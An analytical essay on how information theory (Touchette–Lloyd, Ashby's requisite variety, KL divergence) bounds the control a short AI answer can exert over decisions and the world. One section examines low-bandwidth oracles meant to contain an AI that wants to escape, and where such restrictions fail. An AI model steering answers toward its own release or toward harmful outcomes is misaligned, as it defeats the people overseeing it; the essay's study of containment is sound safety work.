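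Recent work on continuous control also measures information at the action. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, study systems that become disordered without control. They prove that information must flow from the system to the control actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if control stopped. One of their examples is a single bit that flips at random. For a switch that flips this way once a day on average, their formula implies that keeping it off 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits a day. The formula contains no details of the controller, so the minimum is the same whether the AI, the crew or both gather the information.

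Leighton and colleagues then find that the same minimum applies to the information in the controller's internal state if the action depends on that state alone. The AI alone doesn't meet this condition in the panel example, because the crew's presses depend on what the crew sees as well as on the AI's message. Nobody can therefore infer how much the AI knows from the amount of control exerted on the panel. The minimum applies to the AI and the crew together. It would also apply to the AI alone if the crew only carried out a list from the AI.

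### How much of the information belongs to the answer?

The formula counts the message first and then adds whatever the crew contributes beyond it. But the chain rule works in either order, as the online notes *Mutual Information* state explicitly:

I(X;M) + I(X;S|M) = I(X;S) + I(X;M|S).

On the right, the crew's knowledge is counted first, and the message is credited only with what it adds. The totals are equal, but they may be divided differently between the AI and the crew. Suppose the AI sends the complete list of positions and the crew also reads every switch. Counting the message first attributes all 1,000 bits to the AI, while counting the crew's knowledge first attributes them all to the crew. Both attributions are correct, since either source would have been enough.

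The shares can also differ when neither source is enough on its own. Suppose the crew cannot see the switches, only a lamp beside each one. An electrician has wired each lamp at random, with equal chances that it lights when its switch is on or when it is off. The AI has the 1,000 wiring records and sends them all to the crew. Neither the lamps nor the records alone give any information about the switches, but the crew can use them together to work out every position.

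Whichever comes first, the message or the crew, has a share of zero, and the other has a share of 1,000 bits. MIT OpenCourseWare uses the one-bit version of this example to show that learning one variable can increase the information that another provides. In the lamp example, I(X;M) = 0 even though the crew could not have done the job without the answer.

The limit from the length of the answer survives this ambiguity. Even when the crew comes first, the message's share satisfies

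I(X;M|S) ≤ H(M|S) ≤ H(M).

A reply of "yes" or "no" can therefore contribute at most 1 bit in either order, but the order determines how much it contributes.

Facts in the question cause the opposite problem. Suppose the crew reads 20 of the switches, types their positions into its question, and asks the AI which of those 20 to press. The AI replies with a list of those that are on. Its message carries 20 bits about the panel, all of which count towards I(X;M), although the AI learned them from the crew. The theorem does not distinguish between information the AI gets from the question and information it gets from a camera.

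To measure what the answer adds, we have to include in S the facts the crew put in its question. Then I(X;M|S) = 0, because the answer contains nothing about the panel that the crew did not already know. Anyone who estimates an AI's knowledge from I(X;M) alone would overestimate it here and underestimate it in the lamp example.

Neither order measures responsibility. When the AI sends "go" to the original crew, its share of the information is zero whichever source comes first, even though no switch would have moved if it had sent "wait".

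### One contribution, two entries

We can treat the crew as part of the system or as part of the controller, and both describe the same events. In both, the crew reads the same switches and presses the same ones, and I(X;M) is zero. The crew's 1,000 bits appear in the open-loop term if the crew is part of the system, and in the information term if it is part of the controller.

The theorem itself connects the two entries. Write Δ_M for the open-loop term when the crew is part of the system, so that a fixed message is a fixed word such as "go". Once the AI has sent that word, the crew is a sighted controller in its own right. From any starting distribution, the entropy it removes is at most Δ_D plus the information that it has about the panel. Taking the maximum over all starting distributions and all messages gives

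Δ_M ≤ Δ_D + max I(X;S|M=m).

For the panel, this is 1,000 ≤ 0 + 1,000. A large open-loop term for an AI's message can therefore arise because the equipment can merge states by itself, as a master switch that turned everything off would, or because the recipient can find out a lot. Someone who sees only the word "go" and the final state of the panel cannot tell which.

The two descriptions do not always give equally strong bounds. Suppose each switch is on one time in ten, so the panel starts with 469 bits of entropy. The crew still turns everything off, which removes 469 bits. With the crew inside the system, the bound is still 1,000 bits, because the open-loop term covers every possible starting distribution. With the crew in the controller, the bound is 469 bits, the most the crew can learn from this panel.

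The comparison reverses if the crew reads all 1,000 switches after hearing "go" and then presses none of them. If the crew is part of the system, no message has any effect, so the open-loop term is zero and the bound correctly rules out any reduction in entropy. If the crew is part of the controller, I(X;S|M) is still 1,000 bits, so the bound allows the panel to lose all its entropy. Using I(X;D) instead of the two separate terms corrects this, because a decision to press nothing carries no information about the panel.

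The table gives the values for the original example, in which each switch starts with even odds and the AI always sends "go". In the row for the crew's decision, the crew is obedient and equally likely to lean towards starting or not starting.

| Where the recipient is | Tracked state | Controller's output | Open-loop term (bits) | Information term (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
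| Inside the controlled system | Positions of the 1,000 switches | "Go" | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Only the decision is the controlled system | Whether the crew starts work | "Go" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joined to the controller | Positions of the 1,000 switches | List of switches to press | 0 | 1,000, all from the crew | 1,000 |

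## Does the bound limit the decision but not the world?

For an AI that may send one of 2ᵏ possible answers, the claim that the Touchette–Lloyd bound limits control of the recipient's decision but not control of the world rests on four premises:

1. The AI affects the world only through its message, which carries at most k bits.
2. By the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, each bit of information can buy at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the open-loop term.
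3. If the controlled system is the recipient's decision, the open-loop term is small, so k limits the AI's control.
4. If the controlled system is the world, the open-loop term includes whatever the recipient can find out and do, so k does not limit the AI's control.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of an oracle, and premise 2 is the theorem. Premises 3 and 4 are less secure, partly because "control" has several meanings. A controller can make an outcome more certain, choose which outcome occurs, or bring about something that would not otherwise have happened. Each can be measured in bits, but the three measurements can differ greatly for the same event.

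### Making an outcome more certain

The theorem is about entropy reduction. Premise 4 is correct about the world in the case of the panel of 1,000 switches, where the single word "go" led a crew to turn every switch off. But that crew could see the panel. Suppose instead that the crew is blindfolded and has a codebook of 1,024 lists of switches to press, and the AI picks a list with a 10-bit message. The open-loop term for a fixed list is zero, so the AI can remove at most 10 of the panel's 1,000 bits of entropy. It can reach that limit if the lists cover every combination of the first ten switches, because it can then look at those ten and have the crew press the ones that are on.

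So the length of the answer does limit control of the world when the crew is blindfolded. Premise 4 is true only if the recipient or the equipment can turn many starting states into one.

Even where the theorem holds, one bit of information can give a controller far more than one bit of advantage over a blind controller in the same situation. The particle in a box was one example, and Wentworth's *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* gives another, involving a password.

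Premise 3 has a similar problem. Suppose ten managers vote on whether to replace the city's pumps. Each is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, so the votes have 10 bits of entropy. The AI can send one message to all ten. If it says "go ahead", they vote as they were leaning, and if it says "reconsider", they all vote the opposite way. The open-loop term is zero, as it was for a single manager of this kind, so the AI can remove at most 1 bit. It could do this by finding out how the chair leans and saying "reconsider" whenever the chair leans against replacing the pumps. The chair would then always vote in favor, but the other nine votes would be as uncertain as before.

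If the managers are instead obedient, like the crew that starts work on a fixed order, the AI can reduce the entropy of the decision from 10 bits to zero by always saying "vote for". A loudspeaker that could play only "vote for" would have the same effect, even though a message with only one possible value is zero bits long.

Premise 3 therefore overstates the limit on the decision. The theorem limits how much the AI can gain from knowing the managers' leanings, but an AI with obedient managers doesn't need to know them.

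### Choosing which outcome occurs

Selection is the number of distinguishable outcomes the sender can choose among, measured in bits. An AI that always makes the same thing happen has little selection, however certain the result.

Touchette and Lloyd have a formula for this too. For a known starting state x, they measure how precisely the message determines the final state by

I(X';M|x) = H(X'|x) − H(X'|x,M).

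Touchette and Lloyd call the last term the control loss, the uncertainty that remains even when the starting state and the message are both known. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the message, so selection is at most k bits.

The same limit follows from counting messages. If everything except the message is fixed, including the state of the switches, what the crew knows, and how any coins they toss will land, each message leads to exactly one decision and one final state of the world. An AI with 2ᵏ possible messages can therefore choose among at most 2ᵏ decisions and at most 2ᵏ final states.

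With the crew that can see the panel, the AI can choose between two outcomes. If it says "go", every switch ends up off, and if it says "wait", the panel stays as it is. It cannot choose to have only switch 17 on. To choose freely among all possible arrangements, it would need a 1,000-bit message. The word "go" can remove 1,000 bits of entropy while giving the AI only 1 bit of selection. The crew may press any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different lists of switches, but the state of the panel, not the AI, determines which list.

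Premise 4 is false if control means selection, since k limits the AI's choice of final states as well as its choice of decisions. If the message affects the world only through the decision, the data-processing inequality makes the limit on the world at least as strict as the limit on the decision. For example, suppose the AI can tell a crew to lift out a pump's broken motor with either a crane or a hoist, and both work equally well. The AI has 1 bit of selection over the crew's decision but none over whether the pump gets repaired.

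The AI's control over the world can be less limited than its control over the decision if other people also hear the answer. A client might ignore the AI's stock price forecast while other investors trade on it. The AI then has no control over the client's decision but some control over the price. Even so, it cannot choose among more than 2ᵏ outcomes.

An AI may also have selection that it doesn't know how to use. If a manager does the opposite of what they were leaning toward when the AI says "reconsider", the AI has a full bit of selection over the manager's decision. But unless it knows which way the manager leans, it can't tell which decision saying "reconsider" will produce.

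The limit of k bits on selection comes from the number of possible messages, so it does not depend on the Touchette–Lloyd theorem.

### When the limit matters

A one-bit answer can fully control a yes-or-no decision if the AI has a target outcome and the recipient always follows the answer. Restricting an AI to one bit therefore does not protect against the wrong choice between two options, however much depends on it.

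The limit matters even less for an AI that writes ordinary text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token answer can carry up to about 16,600 bits, enough to distinguish 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Most of these are gibberish, and a recipient would treat many of the rest as equivalent, so the AI actually chooses among far fewer. But few practical decisions have anywhere near 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ options. Picking one person out of 8 billion, for example, takes 33 bits, which fits into two tokens.

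The value of k must also include everything about the answer that the recipient can notice. If an AI can say "yes", say "no" or stay silent, it has three messages, or 1.58 bits. If it must say "yes" or "no" but can choose any second of the next minute to answer, it has 120 messages, or 6.9 bits. The extra bits disappear if the recipient ignores the timing or if a device releases every answer at the end of the minute.

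It also matters who chooses the question that the bit answers. In a discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*, a proposal for getting useful answers from an untrustworthy AI, one commenter argues that a choice between two ordinary options can have serious consequences. Another replies that being free to pick an important choice takes more than one bit. The reply is right about the counting. Suppose a plan contains 1,024 yes-or-no choices, and the AI may reverse any one of them. Picking one of the 1,024 altered plans takes 10 bits. If somebody else has already picked out the important choice, the AI needs only 1 bit to decide it.

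### Recipients who do not always obey

Imperfect obedience reduces selection further. Suppose a recipient follows a yes-or-no answer 75% of the time and tosses a coin the rest of the time. Half of the coin tosses agree with the answer anyway, so the decision matches the answer with probability

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

The recipient therefore acts like a communication channel with an error rate of 12.5%, and the formula that Touchette and Lloyd use for a faulty sensor applies. If the AI says "yes" and "no" equally often, the decision carries

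1 − H(0.125) = 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 bits

about the answer, where H(0.125) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 12.5%. The other 0.54 bits are the control loss.

At 0.46 bits, the recipient makes the decision the AI aims for 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the recipient always tossed a coin. Bits are not percentages, so 0.46 bits does not mean that the AI controls less than half of the decision. For a single high-stakes decision, the probability is usually more useful than the number of bits.

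The AI would have more selection over a recipient who was stubborn in a predictable way. Suppose the recipient still follows the answer 75% of the time but otherwise always decides "yes". A "yes" from the AI always leads to a "yes", and a "no" leads to a "no" three times in four. This channel can carry up to 0.56 bits, more than with a coin toss, because the recipient's habit can change only a "no", while a coin toss can change either answer.

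Selection can also be lost between the decision and the world. In the earlier example, the recipient sometimes tosses a coin. If the equipment also does the opposite of what the recipient decides one time in ten, the final state matches the AI's answer 80% of the time, and selection falls from 0.46 bits to 0.28. Here the AI has less selection over the world than over the decision, the reverse of what the original claim would suggest.

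### Changing what would have happened

Neither entropy reduction nor selection measures how unlikely the outcome would have been without the AI. Suppose a floodgate operator, without advice, would open the gate today with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The operator asks an AI whether to open it and obeys the answer. The AI says "open", and the operator opens the gate.

The gate is now about a million times more likely to be open, but the entropy of its position has fallen by only about 0.00002 bits, because it was almost certain to be shut before and is certain to be open now. The AI's selection is 1 bit, since it could have said "keep shut".

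KL divergence can measure this change by comparing the distribution of outcomes when the AI answers with a baseline distribution, so the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no answer, the probability that the gate opens rises from 2⁻²⁰ to 1, and the divergence is 20 bits. If the baseline is a random answer, the probability rises from 1/2 to 1, and the divergence is 1 bit.

The strongest objection to premise 4 concerns this kind of control. It is that a departure from a baseline can only shrink as it passes along a chain of causes. Let P stand for the probabilities when the AI answers and Q for those in the baseline. If the outcome depends on the message in the same way in both cases, then

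KL(P(X')‖Q(X')) ≤ KL(P(M)‖Q(M)).

To prove this, consider the message and the outcome together. The KL divergence of the pair can be split up in two ways:

- the divergence of M, plus the average divergence of X' given M;
- the divergence of X', plus the average divergence of M given X'.

The outcome depends on the message in the same way in both cases, so the average divergence of X' given M is zero, and the divergence of the pair equals the divergence of M. The divergence of the pair is also at least as large as the divergence of X', because the remaining term, the average divergence of M given X', cannot be negative. The divergence of X' is therefore at most the divergence of M, which is the data-processing inequality again, in its version for KL divergence.

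If influence can only be lost with distance, a short answer would seem to have even less influence on the world than it has on the person who reads it. But the right side of the inequality measures how unusual the message is compared with the messages in the baseline, which is not the same as its length. For the floodgate, the two sides depend on the baseline as follows:

| Baseline | Departure of the gate (bits) | Departure of the message (bits) |
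|---|---|---|
| "Open" or "keep shut" at random | 1 | 1 |
| An AI that says "open" one time in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| No answer | 20 | Infinite |

The last entry is infinite because silence counts as a message here. In the baseline the AI is always silent, so "open" has zero probability. The inequality is still true, but it limits nothing. The length of the answer guarantees a limit of k bits only if the baseline makes all messages equally likely.

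The baseline does not justify the distinction between the decision and the world either, because the operator's decision to open the gate has exactly the same probabilities as the gate's opening. Every figure for the gate therefore also applies to the decision.

### Conditions for the inequality

The inequality requires the links of the chain to be in causal order. Suppose a gauge records whether the gate is open but is wrong one time in ten. When the AI answers "open", the gate's position departs by 20 bits from the baseline of no answer, but the gauge's record departs by only 2.5 bits. The inequality allows this because the record comes after the gate. Someone who put the record before the gate would wrongly conclude that the gate's departure was at most 2.5 bits. They would be assuming that a record of "open" means the same thing with or without the AI's answer, when in fact it is almost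 certainly an error if the operator has no advice and certainly correct if the AI has said "open".

People must also respond to each message the same way whether it comes from the AI or the random baseline. If the operator knew the baseline answers were random, they would presumably ignore the answers. The gate would then open about one time in a million in the baseline, and the AI's departure from the baseline would be 20 bits, although the message's departure would still be 1 bit. A comparison with random answers therefore makes sense only if the recipient trusts them as much as the AI's.

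A sighted AI breaks the condition in another way, because the starting state affects both its message and the outcome. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the AI can either leave it alone or flip it. If the AI sees the switch and flips it only when it is on, it sends both messages equally often, just as random answers would. The message's departure from the random baseline is therefore zero, but the switch always ends up off, which is a departure of 1 bit.

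We can correct this by treating the starting state and the message together as the first link. If the baseline messages are independent of the starting state, the inequality becomes

KL(P(X')‖Q(X')) ≤ I(X;M) + KL(P(M)‖Q(M)).

When all 2ᵏ messages are equally likely in the baseline, the right side equals k − H(M|X), which is at most k. As in the Touchette–Lloyd bound, X has to include any mood of the recipient that the AI has adapted its message to.

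In any situation, a random k-bit answer has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of matching the one the AI would have sent. The AI can therefore make any single event at most 2ᵏ times as likely as random answers would. With a yes-or-no answer, it can at most double the probability, however much it knows. With a 10-bit answer, it can multiply the probability by up to 1,024. With a 1,000-token answer, the limit is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be reassuring.

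### Which baseline?

The right baseline depends on what someone wants to know. A city deciding whether to let its operator consult an AI should compare the AI's answers with no answer. Comparing them with random answers would hide most of the risk, which comes from asking the question and obeying the answer. Even a coin toss would raise the probability of an open gate from one in a million to one in two.

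Random answers are a better baseline for judging how much an AI's choice of answer matters once people have decided to ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a random baseline for an oracle that recommends research projects. Because the recommended project would be hard to score by itself, they propose also funding a project picked at random from the same list and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

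The next table compares several recipients. The AI's answer is 1 bit long for every recipient except the blindfolded crew, who receive a 10-bit answer. The departures are those of the final panel, the votes or the gate's position.

| Recipient and answer | Entropy reduction (bits) | Selection (bits) | Departure from no answer (bits) | Departure from random answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew that can see the panel, told "go" | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
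| Blindfolded crew, told which of ten switches to press | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten obedient managers, told "vote for" | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten managers who do the opposite when told "reconsider" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obedient gate operator, told "open" | 0.00002 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

The crews act on the world, while the managers' votes are decisions. In both pairs, who receives the answer determines whether the entropy reduction can exceed the answer's length. Selection and the departure from random answers do not exceed that length in any row.

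### What a short list of answers secures

These limits help explain what the low-bandwidth oracle can and cannot do. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it for a pessimistic case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one possible output would get people to release it. An unrestricted oracle would find and send that output. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of allowed answers, and its designers have to make sure that nothing on the list would lead to its release.

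In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They also want the oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, so that it has no reason to spread a dangerous message over several answers.

If the list of possible answers is short, people can examine every answer before they ask the question. A committee that spent an hour on each answer could review "yes" and "no" in a morning and 1,024 answers in about six months, but it could never review every possible 1,000-token answer. A short list also limits how much worse a malicious oracle can be than a random one. If answering by coin toss would lead to disaster one time in a million, a malicious yes-or-no oracle could raise the risk to at most two in a million, as long as people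 responded to its answers in the same way.

The restriction does not make the remaining answers harmless. If "open" is on the list and opening the floodgate would drown a village, the one-bit oracle can cause that with its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that a "yes" or a "no" would lead to an oracle's release. That seems reasonable for most questions, but not for the question of whether to release the oracle.

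Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because it then determines the outcome instead of describing it. They prefer questions for which the best answer would be the same whether or not the oracle spoke. For example, if investors buy whichever stock an oracle names as the coming week's best, several answers could turn out correct, and the oracle could choose among them. Whether this happens depends on the investors, and shortening the list of stocks would not prevent it.

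Designers can also restrict an oracle's choice without shortening its answers. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a system that may release only a provably correct answer to a formally specified question. The question then determines the answer, and the system can only give it or fail to give it, which leaves at most 1 bit of selection even if the answer is a thousand digits long. But this works only if the question has a single correct answer in a single permitted form. If 1,024 pump designs all provably met a specification, the system could choose among them with 10 bits of selection or slightly more.

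### The claim that survives

The original claim draws its line between the decision and the world, but the length of an answer limits some kinds of control over both and other kinds over neither. For a single answer from a list of 2ᵏ, a more accurate version is:

1. The AI can choose among at most 2ᵏ decisions and at most 2ᵏ final states of the world. It can make any event at most 2ᵏ times as likely as random answers would, if the recipient responds to both in the same way.

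2. The length of the answer does not by itself limit how much more certain the AI can make a decision or a state of the world, or how far it can move either from what would have happened without an answer. The AI's knowledge can add at most k bits to the open-loop term, but the open-loop term itself depends on how the recipient and the equipment respond, and it can be far larger than k.

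## How a capable recipient amplifies a short answer

The word "go" carries at most one bit, but a crew that hears only that word can set a thousand switches correctly because the crew supplies the rest of the information. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described how to account for such cases in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), decades before Touchette and Lloyd.

### Sharing out a choice

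Ashby measures a selection by how much it reduces the number of possibilities. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52 = 5.7 bits. If one person makes a 2-bit selection and another makes a 3-bit selection, they still need at least 0.7 more bits to arrive at a single card. The total selection can never exceed the sum of the separate selections.

But the selectors can divide the work in any proportion. In one of Ashby's examples, a husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest of the choice to his wife. If she narrows it to two models and tosses a coin, the toss supplies the last bit of selection. Ashby uses the term "supplementation" for completing one selector's choice with choices from another source.

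The size of anyone's contribution, in bits, depends on the options they choose from. An exercise in Ashby's book asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. A stamp printed as 15,000 dots, each in one of ten shades, takes about 50,000 bits to specify. If the Queen picks it from three designs, she supplies only 1.58 bits. The figures differ for the same stamp because Ashby measures the act of communication rather than the finished object. He suggests imagining that the designer gives all instructions by telephone. Dictating every dot would take a long call, while "the second one" is enough for a printer who already has the three designs. Similarly, an AI can give a short answer because somebody else has already worked out what each possible answer will lead to.

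Ashby compares supplementation to a crane. The driver's effort moves only the control handle, while coal or oil supplies the energy that lifts the load. An engineer who designs cranes sees no amplification, since no more energy comes out than went in. The driver does see amplification, because loading the ship by hand would be slower, if it were possible at all. Ashby says that both are right. He adds that the simplest amplifier is a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father is willing to lift them for him. The father is a closer analogy than the crane for people who carry out an AI's answers, because he can refuse.

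Amplification can go further when one controller builds another. Suppose a water bath needs 100 temperature corrections a day, each a 1-bit choice between heating and cooling. A person would have to make 36,500 choices a year. Ashby supposes that the same person could instead use 1,000 bits of selection to build a thermostat. In its first year, the thermostat would make about 36 times as many bits of selection as went into building it. After ten years the factor would be 365, with no further work from the builder. The extra bits come from the water, whose temperature the thermostat keeps measuring.

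Choosing a device can take even less information than building one. In another of Ashby's examples, someone whose electricity supply fluctuates hundreds of times a second picks a voltage stabilizer from a catalogue of three items. The choice takes 1.58 bits. If the supply fluctuates 200 times a second and each fluctuation needs a 1-bit correction, the stabilizer makes 6.3 billion bits of selections in a year. Ashby concludes that the capacity of the first controller (here, the buyer) does not limit that of the second (the stabilizer). An AI that could say only "first", "second" or "third" could have given the same advice.

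Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on what a single controller can do directly. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcome. K is the variety that the system absorbs passively, as thick walls absorb changes in the weather. Rearranged, the law limits the reduction in variety to V(R) + K, which resembles the information term plus the open-loop term in the Touchette–Lloyd bound. The match is not exact, because a controller that picks its responses at random has variety without information.

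A large K can make up for a small choice of actions, just as a large open-loop term can make up for a short answer. People often quote the law without K, which implies that a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version with the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids many different poisons.

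### What an organization adds to the answer

Suppose a water company asks an AI whether to replace the pumps at its 200 stations, and the AI says "yes". The pipes at each station fit one of 32 pump layouts, and neither the AI nor the head office knows which. Choosing the right layout takes 5 bits per station, or 1,000 bits for all 200. The AI's one bit determines whether the work goes ahead, and the engineers choose the layouts. The company relies on local knowledge, skill, resources and authority to carry out the work, and these affect the bound in different ways.

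**Local knowledge** comes from the engineers' inspection of the pipes. It is the only one of the four that appears as bits in the information term, where it accounts for all 1,000. In a similar example from Ashby, twenty men have to keep the temperature and humidity constant in 2,000 rooms. They might fail if they adjusted every room by hand but succeed if they maintained 2,000 air conditioners. Each air conditioner gets its information directly from its own room.

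An engineer needs skill to turn the inspection into a suitable decision. An apprentice might measure every pipe correctly and still choose the wrong layouts. The decision would then carry fewer than the 1,000 bits about the pipes that the measurements carry. Most of an engineer's skill concerns pumps in general, so it doesn't add to the information about these particular stations, but it determines how much of that information the engineer can use.

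**Resources** determine which decisions can have an effect. Without pumps, cranes and money, a perfect list of layouts would still carry 1,000 bits about the pipes, but nothing at the stations would change. In the bound, resources affect the response rule and therefore the open-loop term.

**Authority** gets other people to do what the work requires, such as closing roads, shutting off the water and sending out 200 crews. It is also part of the response rule, but a company can withhold it while keeping everything else the work needs. If two managers must sign before any crew leaves, the AI's "yes" has no effect until they do, even though the engineers and cranes are ready.

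An AI can partly make up for a recipient's missing knowledge or skill with a longer answer. If it had drawings of all the stations, it could send the 1,000-bit list of layouts and add instructions for a novice. It cannot send a crane, although it might persuade someone to lend one. Limiting the length of answers therefore restricts an AI most when its recipient knows little, as with the blindfolded crew. Only experiments can show how much real recipients differ in this respect.

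### A password and a million bits

If a recipient already has nearly everything it needs, the last piece of information can be far more useful than its length suggests. Wentworth asked whether a system that observes N more bits can perform at most N more bits of optimization, meaning steering the world towards a goal.

To make this precise, Wentworth gives a controller a random goal, G, that is independent of the initial state of the world. The controller may observe part of that state before it acts. The number of bits of optimization is the most an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome, X', which is the maximum of I(G;X') over all ways of choosing actions. The result fits the conjecture for the switch that a controller can only leave alone or flip. If the switch is equally likely to start on or off, a blind controller can't convey anything about its goal, while a controller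 that sees the switch can convey 1 bit.

Wentworth's counterexample is a channel that can carry a million bits but requires a random 50-bit password. The controller sends a guess at the password together with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome. If it is wrong, the outcome is zero. The capacity is then roughly a million bits times the probability of guessing correctly, which gives these values for a controller that knows part of the password:

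| Password digits known | Chance of a correct guess | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2⁵⁰ | 0.0000000009 |
| 30 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 0.95 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | Certain | 1,000,000 |

Fifty bits of observation add almost a million bits of capacity, and the last digit alone adds 500,000. The conjecture is false.

This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because conveying a goal is different from reducing entropy. If the goal is a random million-digit string, a successful controller makes the outcome as uncertain as possible to anyone who does not know the goal.

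To compare the example directly with the theorem, suppose the password protects a memory that starts with a million random bits, and a controller wants to set them all to zero. A wrong password leaves the memory unchanged. A controller that knows the password removes a million bits of entropy with 50 bits of information. The open-loop term is also a million bits, because one possible starting distribution has a known password and a random memory. The bound is therefore 1,000,050 bits, and the controller stays within it.

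The capacity to convey a goal also never exceeds the size of the message. Since the goal is independent of the initial state X,

I(G;X') ≤ I(G;X'|X) ≤ I(G;M|X) ≤ H(M|X).

The first step holds because learning an independent X cannot make the outcome less informative about the goal. The second follows from the data-processing inequality, because for a given X the goal can affect the outcome only through the message. The third holds because information about a message cannot exceed its entropy. In Wentworth's example, the guess and the message together have 1,000,050 digits, and the password fixes 50 of them, leaving a million for the goal. An AI limited to "yes" and "no" can convey at most 1 bit of information about its goal, however much it has observed.

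A short answer can still add a great deal to the recipient's capacity. Suppose a crew knows 49 digits of the password, has its own million-digit message, and gets only one attempt. It asks the AI for the last digit. A correct answer raises the crew's capacity from 500,000 bits to a million, and a false one reduces it to zero if the crew believes it. The AI can choose whether the crew gets in but not what the crew writes.

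There is also a sense in which N observed bits add at most N. *Do-Divergence* compares what a controller achieves with what would happen if it took each action just as often but without observing anything. The KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes is at most the mutual information between the controller's observations and its actions. This is a special case of the earlier inequality for a sighted AI, in which the baseline sends each message as often as the sighted AI does.

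*Do-Divergence* applies the result to Maxwell's demon, which opens and closes a small door to gather n gas molecules on one side of a box. If the demon works the door without looking, each molecule is equally likely to end up on either side. Gathering them all is a departure of n bits, so the demon needs at least n bits of information to do it. In the password example, knowing all 50 digits raises the chance of getting in from 1 in 2⁵⁰ to certainty, a departure of 50 bits. For the crew that lacks one digit, learning that digit raises the chance from one half to certainty, a departure of 1 bit.

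### Who supplied the bits?

A password is valuable only because somebody has built a lock that responds to it. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a reply to Wentworth's question, dr s (2023) asks what else is needed. dr s models the world as a string of bits that changes by reversible rules. These rules never destroy information, so a lock cannot simply overwrite the bits it protects.

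The smallest lock in this model checks whether two bits, a and b, are equal. If they are, it swaps two other bits, c and d. It also needs a pair of spare bits, set to 0 and 1, and works in three steps:

1. If a is 1, swap the spare bits.
2. If b is 1, swap the spare bits again.
3. If the second spare bit is 1, swap c and d.

When a and b are equal, the first two steps either do nothing or cancel out, so the second spare bit is still 1 and the lock opens. Afterwards, the spare bits record whether a and b matched, so the lock needs a fresh pair for its next use. dr s calls the spare bits fuel.

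Anyone who wants to use the lock also has to know the rules. When each swap involves four positions in the string, dr s finds that describing every swap always takes more bits than the swaps control. In a string of 4 million bits, a position takes 22 bits to specify, so listing the swaps for a million-bit block takes 88 million bits. But if the swaps follow a regular pattern, describing the pattern takes only 108 bits. This is why a thief with a stolen password can empty a bank account without reading the bank's software.

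One commenter on the post objected to crediting the person who uses the lock, and gave the example of a button that opens or closes many doors at once. Pressing it may produce a very specific arrangement of doors, but the commenter argued that most of the optimization went into building the button, which leaves 1 bit for the person who presses it. dr s replied that the button allows only one bit of action. The password example has, in effect, as many switches as doors, and anyone with the password can set each one separately.

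The commenter then gave the example of a stolen online game account, whose 40-bit login might give a thief control of enormous resources. Someone who knew nothing about the game could do little with the login, so the commenter concluded that the thief's earlier knowledge should count too. dr s agreed that knowledge of the rules matters but doubted that it leads to a strict limit, because people can store that knowledge in compressed form. dr s thought a little knowledge can produce a lot of control only if the world is already set up to allow it.

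By Ashby's arithmetic, 1,000 doors have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements. The button's wiring reduces these to two, a selection of 999 bits, and the person supplies the last bit by pressing the button or not. The commenter is therefore right about the person's share, though dr s is also right that a password can give its owner a much larger one. *Proof Explained* takes a view close to the commenter's, treating the open-loop term as a measure of how far the environment reduces entropy by itself.

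When people agree in advance to act on an AI's answer, a short answer can set off a large action. Suppose a city prepares two detailed evacuation plans and asks an AI which one to carry out. The planners have chosen every bus route and shelter, and the AI chooses between the plans, so it contributes 1 bit. It would contribute more if it had also written the plans, since it would then have chosen the options as well.

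### One answer, a million people

A single answer can also affect many recipients at once. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and each independently has an even chance of withdrawing their savings today. Their joint decisions have a million bits of entropy. Someone then publicly asks an AI whether customers should withdraw their money, and every customer obeys its yes-or-no answer.

Now either everyone withdraws or nobody does, so the entropy of the joint decisions is at most 1 bit. It is exactly 1 bit if the AI is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", and zero if its answer is certain in advance. The answer has therefore removed at least 999,999 bits of entropy. As with the ten obedient managers, the AI does not need to know anyone's leaning, and the open-loop term is a million bits.

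If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, each customer's decision has 1 bit of entropy, the same as without the AI. The entire reduction in entropy comes from the customers deciding alike, so someone who studied a single customer would find no reduction.

Without the AI, the bank would face about 500,000 withdrawals, with a standard deviation of 500. If it held enough cash for 510,000, it would have almost no chance of running out. With the AI, it faces a million withdrawals half the time.

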